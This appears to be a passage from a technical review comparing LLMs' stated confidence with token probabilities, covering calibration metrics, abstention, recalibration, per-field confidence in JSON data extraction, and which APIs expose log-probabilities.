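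On questions they had answered wrongly, the models also gave their own wrong answers 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answers, and about as much as the correct answers. The prompt didn't identify the source of each answer.

An AUROC of 0.702 is compatible with such weak separation, because a number can achieve much of it just by recognising hard questions.

### Multiple choice and decisions to abstain

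Four-option questions avoid differences in wording because the model answers with a single digit. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) converted 1,000 SimpleQA questions to this format. They recorded the probability of the chosen digit and, in a separate call, asked the model to rate its confidence in the answer using one of ten classes. They used another 1,000 questions to fit corrections for both scores.

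| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token | ECE, stated | ECE, stated, corrected | ECE, token | ECE, token, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.533 | 0.631 | 0.241 | 0.018 | 0.388 | 0.033 |
| GPT-4o | 0.546 | 0.746 | 0.266 | 0.001 | 0.257 | 0.037 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.559 | 0.681 | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.242 | 0.107 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.604 | 0.703 | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.290 | 0.079 |

The token probability ranked answers better than stated confidence in all four models. Stated confidence had the lower ECE in three of them before correction and in all four after both corrections. The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o where it describes its correction, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.746 in the detailed results.

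Kumaran and colleagues mainly tested whether models act on their confidence. When they offered GPT-4o a fifth option for cases without a clearly correct answer, it chose that option for 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 63.7% to 69.1%. It abstained more often when its token-based confidence in its original answer was lower. The researchers also changed Gemma 3 27B's activations directly. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they pushed the activations towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when they pushed them towards high confidence.

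Stated confidence was a poor guide to whether the model was right, but it also predicted abstention, even after controlling for token probability. For GPT-4o, with controls such as question difficulty included, pseudo-$R^2$ (a measure of fit) was 0.153 using token probability, 0.148 using stated confidence and 0.215 using both.

The experiments are also relevant to JSON prompts that tell a model to return `null` below some confidence level. When Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o explicit thresholds, it followed them only loosely. In their fitted model, at a threshold of 46%, GPT-4o was as likely to withhold an answer with a corrected token probability of 80% as to give it. An instruction to return `null` below 80% could therefore suppress many answers that meet the requirement. A program that applies the cutoff itself avoids this, as long as the number it uses is well calibrated.

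### After a user suggests a wrong answer

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) measured stated confidence and token probabilities before and after a user pushed a plausible wrong answer. Qwen2.5-7B gave short answers to TriviaQA questions and stated its confidence in a separate field. The program could read that field both times for 195 questions.

| Signal | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
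|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 | 0.497 | 0.375 |
| Token score | 0.852 | 0.630 | 0.230 | 0.411 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 | 0.220 | 0.203 |

The token score was far better than stated confidence at ranking answers before the user's message, but worse afterwards. A plausible explanation is that the wrong answer was now in the conversation. A model can easily copy an answer that is already there, so that answer can get a high probability whether or not it is true.

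The token score's 0.22 drop in AUROC is more certain than stated confidence's final lead of 0.10. With 195 answers, the Hanley–McNeil approximation gives each AUROC after the message a 95% margin of about ±0.07 or ±0.08, and only the drop is well outside that margin. The lower ECE for stated confidence isn't a clear improvement. Accuracy fell from 59% to 44% while average stated confidence fell from 0.28 to 0.10, so the model was underconfident by about 0.3 both before and after the message.

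This result comes from one model on one dataset, but it suggests a risk for any prompt that contains a candidate answer, such as a user's guess or a draft from another model. P(True), the probability the model assigns to "true" when judging a proposed answer, hardly changed and may be a better choice for such prompts, though it requires another model call.

### JSON confidences for questions about images

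The comparison closest to a JSON confidence field comes from models that answer questions about images. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of these models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The prompt asked for an option label, followed by a JSON object with a confidence from 0 to 100 for every option. The token score was the probability of the chosen label, rescaled so that the options' probabilities added up to 1.

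On the three general benchmarks, MMBench, MMStar and ConBench, the token score had a higher AUROC than stated confidence in all 21 comparisons. For the two OpenAI models, however, stated confidence had the lower ECE.

| Model | Benchmark | ECE, stated | ECE, token | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | MMBench | 0.060 | 0.076 | 0.697 | 0.913 |
| | MMStar | 0.217 | 0.284 | 0.590 | 0.740 |
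| | ConBench | 0.084 | 0.123 | 0.777 | 0.905 |
| GPT-4o mini | MMBench | 0.081 | 0.134 | 0.776 | 0.887 |
| | MMStar | 0.191 | 0.437 | 0.619 | 0.658 |
| | ConBench | 0.141 | 0.197 | 0.648 | 0.805 |

The JSON numbers have the lower ECE for both models, but the label's probability is better for filtering out wrong answers.

On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, the JSON numbers instead ranked answers better than the token score did for four of the five open models. For InternVL2.5-4B, AUROC was 0.777 with the JSON numbers and 0.316 with the token score. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means wrong answers usually had higher label probabilities than correct ones. Dang and colleagues attribute such results to the difficulty of the questions, but a mistake in matching labels to options could also cause them.

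The results on AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, also show signs of such a mistake. The paper's precision–recall figures imply that GPT-4o got about 21% right, against about 79% for the much smaller MiniCPM-V-2.6. The general benchmarks therefore seem more reliable than the two with odd results.

Missing confidence values could also have affected the comparison. When a reply lacked one, Dang and colleagues entered 50. This may have lowered the scores of models that often broke the format, and could help explain why the stated confidence of Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an AUROC below 0.5 on all three general benchmarks. A production system should record a missing value as missing, so that it doesn't look like a real estimate of 50%.

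### Why the comparisons disagree

Kim and Kang measured how much several choices change the difference between stated confidence and token score. The table shows the average size of each change.

| Choice | ECE, bare question | ECE, original prompt | AUROC, bare question | AUROC, original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match instead of looser grading | 0.181 | 0.005 | 0.033 | 0.027 |
| First token instead of geometric mean | 0.054 | 0.060 | 0.070 | 0.026 |
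| Another way of calculating ECE | up to 0.027 | up to 0.010 | | |

Moving from the bare question to the original prompt changed ECE by 0.287 and AUROC by 0.189, a larger effect than any of these. Studies that measure the token score in different contexts can therefore produce different results even with the same models and questions.

After a bare question, the token score is below accuracy and the stated confidence is above it, so the grading rule has a large effect. Stricter grading lowers accuracy, which brings it closer to the token score and further from the stated confidence. With the original prompt, both scores are above accuracy, so stricter grading widens both gaps by about the same amount.

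What a token probability can measure depends on the task. The format of the reply matters far more for free answers than for option labels, because a free answer can be worded in many ways and a label in only one. But even on short labels, token probability isn't always the better measure. In the text classification tests of Merdjanovska and colleagues, digit-weighted confidence did slightly better than the label's token probability.

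Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of metric. When researchers held the answers fixed and read the token score in the prompt that produced them, it usually ranked the answers better than stated confidence did. Neither score consistently has the lower ECE, because ECE depends on how far each score lies from the model's accuracy on that set of questions. For a program that filters answers, the ranking results are more relevant.

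### Whether recalibration closes the gap

Recalibration fits a function that maps a score to the accuracy observed on labelled answers. Kumaran and colleagues recalibrated stated confidence with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. This reduced ECE to 0.032 or less in every model. But the curve can't reverse the order of two scores, so a wrong answer that scored above a right one can't end up below it. The AUROC of GPT-4o's stated confidence stayed at 0.546, compared with 0.746 for its token probability.

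For the token probabilities, the paper uses temperature scaling, which divides the model's internal scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. With more than two options, this can change how answers to different questions rank against each other, although the paper treats this method, too, as preserving the ranking. Suppose the model gives one answer 0.50 and each of three alternatives 0.167. On another question, it gives two options 0.49 each and the other two 0.01 each. At a temperature of 2, the top probability falls to 0.37 on the first question and 0.44 on the second, so their order reverses. A developer who rescales the probabilities of an `enum` field this way should measure AUROC again after rescaling.

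A correction also applies only to the context in which the developer fitted it. Kim and Kang tested isotonic corrections on token scores taken after a bare question. The average Brier score was 0.196 with a correction fitted in that same context and 0.320 with one fitted in the original prompt, which is worse than the 0.25 from writing 0.5 for every answer. Developers therefore have reason to refit the correction when they change the instructions or the schema.

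### Whether combining the signals helps

In the multiple-choice experiment, the correlation between stated confidence and token probability was only 0.32 to 0.43, and in Gemma 3 27B, six measures of token probability explained only 10% of the variance in stated confidence. If each signal contained information about correctness that the other lacked, combining them should predict correctness better than either alone.

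Dang and colleagues tried this with a logistic regression on five inputs: the token score, the JSON confidence, the agreement between them, the top option's lead over the second, and how widely the model's probability was spread over the options. They required every weight to be positive, so a rise in any of these signs of reliability could only raise the regression's output. They then shifted all the outputs by a constant on the log-odds scale so that average confidence matched accuracy on validation data.

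Combining the two signals usually lowered ECE. For GPT-4o on MMBench, it fell from 0.060, the better signal's original value, to 0.019. Some of that gain must come from recalibration, which would also have helped either signal alone. The effect on ranking was mixed. For GPT-4o and the five open models on the three general benchmarks, the combination had a higher AUROC than the better single signal in nine of 18 cases, with differences ranging from −0.045 to +0.044.

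The earlier study of commitment offers a possible reason. In models that answered without reasoning, the part of the stated rating that token probability couldn't explain predicted whether the model would keep its answer, but not whether the answer was right.

Combining stated confidence with a token-probability score takes little extra work when an API already returns both. It could help when a model states the same confidence for most answers, because the token score can distinguish between those answers. To test the combined score fairly, a developer can compare it with a recalibrated token score on labelled answers that weren't used to fit either score.

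## Confidence fields in data extraction

Businesses use language models to copy names, dates and amounts from invoices, forms and records into databases. A document can have dozens of fields, and a confidence key seems an easy way to choose which values a person should check. The right value is usually in the document, unlike the answer to a trivia question, but a bad scan can cause an error before the model writes anything.

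### Errors that begin with the scan

In *Beyond Logprobs* (2026), Kumar, who works for the software company Perfios, compared confidence signals on DocILE, a collection of real business invoices with 55 kinds of field. GPT-4o extracted 1,339 values, of which Kumar used 1,072 to train classifiers and 267 to test them. Kumar counted a value as wrong unless it matched the labelled text exactly or almost exactly. GPT-4o got 26.6% wrong, about 71 of the test values.

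GPT-4o also stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, in response to a prompt that described what each range meant. The paper doesn't specify whether this number came in JSON. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.692, compared with 0.705 for the average log-probability of the value's tokens. With so few errors, the Hanley–McNeil approximation gives each figure a 95% margin of about ±0.07, so the two signals did about equally well.

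Kumar's own method, EXTRACTCONF, feeds 40 measurements into a trained classifier. Some describe the token probabilities, and others come from optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns an image of text into characters and gives each word a confidence score. The method also measures how sharp the image is around the value and compares the results of two prompts. The first prompt lists every field by name, so the model tends to write something for each. The second tells the model to list the values it finds in the document. If a tax number appears only in the first reply, the model may have invented it.

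| Signal | Trained classifier? | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | no | 0.692 | 0.163 |
| Average token log-probability | no | 0.705 | 0.245 |
| Agreement among five samples | no | 0.744 | 0.075 |
| Token probabilities | yes | 0.880 | 0.180 |
| OCR | yes | 0.896 | 0.197 |
| All signals except the second extraction | yes | 0.911 | 0.184 |
| All signals | yes | 0.928 | 0.199 |
| All signals, recalibrated | yes | 0.926 | 0.034 |

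Kumar argues that extraction errors come from the document, not the model. Suppose an invoice total is 1,850.00, but a crease runs through the 8 and the OCR software reads 1,350.00. A model that receives the OCR text copies 1,350.00. It assigns each digit a probability near 1 and may well state a confidence of 0.98, because the value matches the OCR text. Both numbers measure only how accurately the model copied that text. Only the OCR software's low confidence in that word, or a check of the image, could reveal the error.

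The example is sound, but the table doesn't support the claim that most errors are of this kind. If they were, token probabilities would be of little use in detecting them, yet a classifier trained on token probabilities reached 0.880, which is within the margin of error of the 0.896 for OCR. Most of the improvement from 0.705 to 0.928 therefore comes from training a classifier, and the document signals add a smaller amount.

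Training may help partly because an average can obscure a single low-probability token. If a bank account number has eleven tokens with a probability of 0.99 and one with 0.40, the geometric mean is 0.92. The classifier also received the lowest token probability, which is 0.40 in this example, and the type of each field, so it could learn that some types fail more often. The 40 measurements did not include stated confidence, so the experiment can't show whether a confidence field would add useful information.

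One of Kumar's headline results, 99.1% accuracy when the program accepts the most confident 80% of values, can't be right. Only 73.4% of all values were correct, so even a perfect ranking would give 73.4/80, or about 92%. The AUROC figures don't depend on that result. The trained classifier also reached an AUROC of 0.858 on 828 fields from shop receipts, without retraining.

Models that read images directly can fail in the same way. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) used a plain-text prompt to ask Qwen2-VL-2B to identify the food in 100 photographs from four options. When Ferdous severely darkened the photographs, accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but average stated confidence fell by only 0.029, to 0.87, and average token probability by 0.057. The study tested a small model on food photographs, not invoices, but the result is a reason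 to check image quality before extraction instead of relying on stated confidence or token probability afterwards.

### One number for the record or one for each field

A single `confidence` key at the end of a record could mean the chance that a typical field is right or the chance that every field is right, and the two can differ widely. Goh and Mueller (2025), in *Real-Time Error Detection for LLM Structured Outputs*, tested five models on four extraction datasets. They work for Cleanlab, which sells the scoring method that performed best in their comparison. Their fuller account, *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026), reports that on a dataset with 56 categories of personal information, GPT-5 got 97.9% of fields right but only 46% of documents entirely right. A well-calibrated confidence value should therefore average 0.979 on that dataset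 if it refers to a typical field, and 0.46 if it refers to the whole record.

Multiplying the confidence numbers for the fields doesn't reliably give the chance that the whole record is correct. With 56 fields at 0.979 each, the product is 0.30, well below the actual figure of 0.46, because errors tended to fall in the same documents. On financial news, with seven fields and a field accuracy of 94.9%, the product is 0.69, close to the actual figure of 0.70.

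A schema can instead pair each value with its own number:

```json
{
  "invoice_date": {"value": "2024-02-12", "confidence": 0.98},
  "total_amount": {"value": "1530.50", "confidence": 0.40}
}
```

This layout shows a reviewer which values to check. It also has the model write each number after the value it rates. However, the model may copy its earlier numbers. After ten fields marked 0.95, another 0.95 may be the most likely text whatever the eleventh value is.

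*Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models* (Ishii, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) tested separate confidence numbers on question answering. The models answered 1,000 Japanese questions that each required two or three facts. Before giving each answer, they wrote each fact as an *evidence triple* of subject, relation and object, such as (Tokyo Tower, height, 333 m). The aim was to detect right answers that relied on a wrong fact, which resemble a plausible record with one bad field. The table shows the AUROC for detecting them.

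| Confidence used | Phi-4 | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence among the triples | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| One number for all the evidence | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Answer's confidence | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

Confidence in the answer should do badly at this, because the method looks only for cases where the answer is right. The comparison with a single confidence number for all the evidence is more relevant, but the two kinds of confidence were measured differently. The models stated the single number, whereas the confidence in each triple was the share of ten sampled replies that contained it.

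The paper also compares asking a model to state one confidence number per triple with asking for one number for all the evidence. It measures the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of triples kept. Separate numbers raised this area clearly for GPT-4.1 mini, from 0.728 to 0.791, and a little for Phi-4, from 0.545 to 0.574. For Llama 4 Maverick, the area barely changed, from 0.712 to 0.710. ECE was slightly worse with separate numbers for two of the three models.

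Asking for separate confidences may also make the overall confidence better calibrated. When Llama 4 Maverick wrote the triples and their confidences before its answer, the ECE of its stated confidence in the answer fell from 0.42 to 0.24. Some of this drop probably came from higher accuracy, which also improved when the model wrote out the evidence. A developer who wants both in JSON could try putting the overall confidence last.

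Models can still report high confidence in values that are slightly wrong. Ishii and colleagues examined 90 wrong triples that had received the highest possible confidence. In 49% of them, the error was a number or date close to the right one, such as 1873 for 1871. On an invoice, a model could make a similar error by copying the delivery date instead of the invoice date and still report high confidence.

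### Scoring every field in one call

A developer can also have a second model, often called a judge, score the fields. In the Cleanlab benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini judged all the extractions after seeing the original request, the schema and the finished JSON. It either returned the scores for every field in one JSON object or scored each field in a separate call. The separate calls consistently had the higher AUROC.

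Goh and Mueller attribute this to the amount of matching involved. To check one value, the judge has to match it to the right part of the schema, the right instruction and the right passage of the document. In a single call, it has to do this for every field at once. Separate calls cost more, and one company with over 50 fields per document ran into its provider's rate limits.

Cleanlab's own method outperformed both versions. The company's interest in that result is a reason for caution, but it had no obvious stake in which of the two versions did better.

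None of this tests a confidence field that the extracting model writes in its own reply. The single call comes closest, since it also produces many scores in one JSON object. A model that extracts the values at the same time has even more to do, so its per-field scores may well have the same problem.

Per-field scores still had an advantage over a single score for the whole document. The judge tended to miss mistakes in some fields when it gave only an overall score, but caught them when it had to write something about every field.

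If a program needs one number as well, the way it combines the fields matters. In an example from Goh and Mueller, a model extracts four values from a short invoice and gets the date and the amount wrong. Cleanlab's scores are 0.99 for the vendor, 0.03 for the date, 0.16 for the amount and 0.98 for the currency. The ordinary average is 0.54, which hides how bad the record is. Cleanlab uses a harmonic mean as one ingredient of its document score:

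$$\frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/S_i} = \frac{4}{\frac{1}{0.99}+\frac{1}{0.03}+\frac{1}{0.16}+\frac{1}{0.98}} \approx 0.10$$

Here $n$ is the number of fields and $S_i$ is the score of field $i$. One very low score lowers the result, which is appropriate when a single wrong field makes the record wrong.

Testing the calibration of a confidence field requires reliable labels. Goh and Mueller found that one public dataset listed the date of an examination, 18/01/1960, as a person's date of birth. Judged against that label, a model that correctly left the date of birth empty with high confidence would have looked overconfident. Goh and Mueller corrected or rewrote the data for their benchmark. A developer who calibrates a confidence field on old company records may have to do the same.

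### A number with nothing behind it

In the forum post *Structured Output Confidence Score*, a developer describes a schema with a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each extracted object. The model sometimes wrote 100 when the input was gibberish. This is one person's report, and it doesn't name the model or give a count of such cases.

Usman (2026) ran a controlled test of forced answers in *PhantomFill*, though without a confidence key. Thirteen models had to describe the public reaction to social media posts that showed the number of likes and replies but not the replies, so any specific description was invented. The models answered in prose, in JSON that allowed `null` or "insufficient_evidence", or in JSON with every field required and no such option. The table shows how often they invented a reaction.

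| Model | Prose | JSON with a way out | JSON, all required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5's results are the clearest evidence that the schema affects whether a model invents reactions. It almost never invented them in prose, always did when the schema left no alternative, and stopped when the schema offered an alternative. Most of the open-weight models already invented reactions in prose, so the schema can explain only a small part of their behaviour. Haiku's rate was 0% because it refused to fill in the form, which a program would treat as an invalid reply.

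Allowing `null` is therefore worth doing but may not be enough. Usman also tested five open-weight models using constrained decoding, with a schema that permitted a value for declining to answer. None of the models used that value for the sentiment, themes or sample reaction in 40 replies each. An instruction not to infer sentiment also did not help GPT-5.5 when the schema required an answer, although that test had only ten trials per model.

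In another test, GPT-5.5 filled in forms about customer calls that nobody had transcribed, and the type of field affected whether it invented an answer. It chose a sentiment from the fixed list in all 20 cases but never invented a customer quote, because it could write "no quote available" in the text field. A numeric confidence key has no room for such a remark, but a model could honestly give an invented sentiment a confidence of 0.05. Usman's forms had no confidence key, so this test doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 would have done that.

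Empty fields need a rule of their own. Two benchmarks from 2026 share the name ExtractBench, and both treat an empty value as a possible right answer. *ExtractBench* (2026), published in July, gives credit for `null` when the document leaves a field blank. *ExtractBench* (2026), published in February, separates values that a model invented from values that it missed. A confidence field should follow the same logic:

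```json
{"tax_number": {"value": null, "confidence": 0.97}}
```

A confidence of 0.97 on an empty tax number field should mean that the model is 97% sure the invoice has no tax number. But a model could also interpret confidence as how sure it is that it found something, and write 0, so the confidence field's description should specify which meaning applies.

Placeholder values are a poor substitute for a confidence field. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extraction from images, prompts models to fill a required text field with "#" characters when they can't extract a value. If the field has a fixed list of options and the schema gives no default, they are to choose the first option. A program can recognise "#", but it can't tell whether an option was extracted or chosen by default.

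One clear benefit of a required key is that the output includes the number. Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology*, asked 48 models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 10 on medical exam questions. They recovered 13,362 answers from the unstructured replies but only 12,307 confidence scores, so about 8% were missing. Some models gave no score despite the request, and others reached the token limit first. In a small pilot by Ferdous, the SmolVLM model gave a readable number in only one of five attempts.

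A schema keeps models from ignoring the request for a confidence score, but it doesn't lift the token limit or make the score informative. The scores that Naderi and colleagues did recover had an AUROC of at most 0.626, and a score that a model would have omitted without a schema may carry little information.

### Which APIs return token probabilities

Many alternatives to a stated confidence number need token probabilities, whose availability in late 2026 depends on the provider, the model and sometimes the schema.

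OpenAI's API reference, *Create a model response*, lists `message.output_text.logprobs` among the extra data a developer can request, but not every model has returned these log-probabilities. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a forum report from January 2026, a developer switched reasoning off and sent GPT-5.1 the same short message with and without a JSON schema. The model returned nine log-probabilities without the schema and none with it. GPT-4.1 returned them even with a schema.

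Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, describes a request that worked on GPT-5.4 but not on GPT-5.4 mini. A contributor to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* writes that OpenAI's reasoning models have never returned log-probabilities. OpenAI may have changed some of this since. A developer should test the exact model, schema and reasoning setting, and check that the returned list isn't empty, because a request can succeed without returning log-probabilities.

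Anthropic does not return token log-probabilities. Its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* guide, which covers models as recent as Claude Fable 5.2, states that the API ignores requests for them through this interface and always leaves the field empty. Goh and Mueller also list Anthropic among the providers that give no access to token probabilities. The OpenAI-compatible interface returns only one reply per request, so measuring agreement among five samples takes five calls.

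Google's support for token probabilities is harder to establish. In late 2025, Goh and Mueller could score Gemini 2.5 outputs by token probability but couldn't get the probabilities from Gemini 3 Pro. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reports that Google's OpenAI-compatible interface rejected the parameter that requests them when he tried it with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Neither result shows whether Gemini 4 returns token probabilities.

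Developers who run an open-weight model on their own machines can read every token's probability, but they may not be able to if they use a hosted copy of the same model. For example, Ishii and colleagues couldn't get token probabilities for Llama 4 Maverick or Phi-4 from Microsoft's Azure service.
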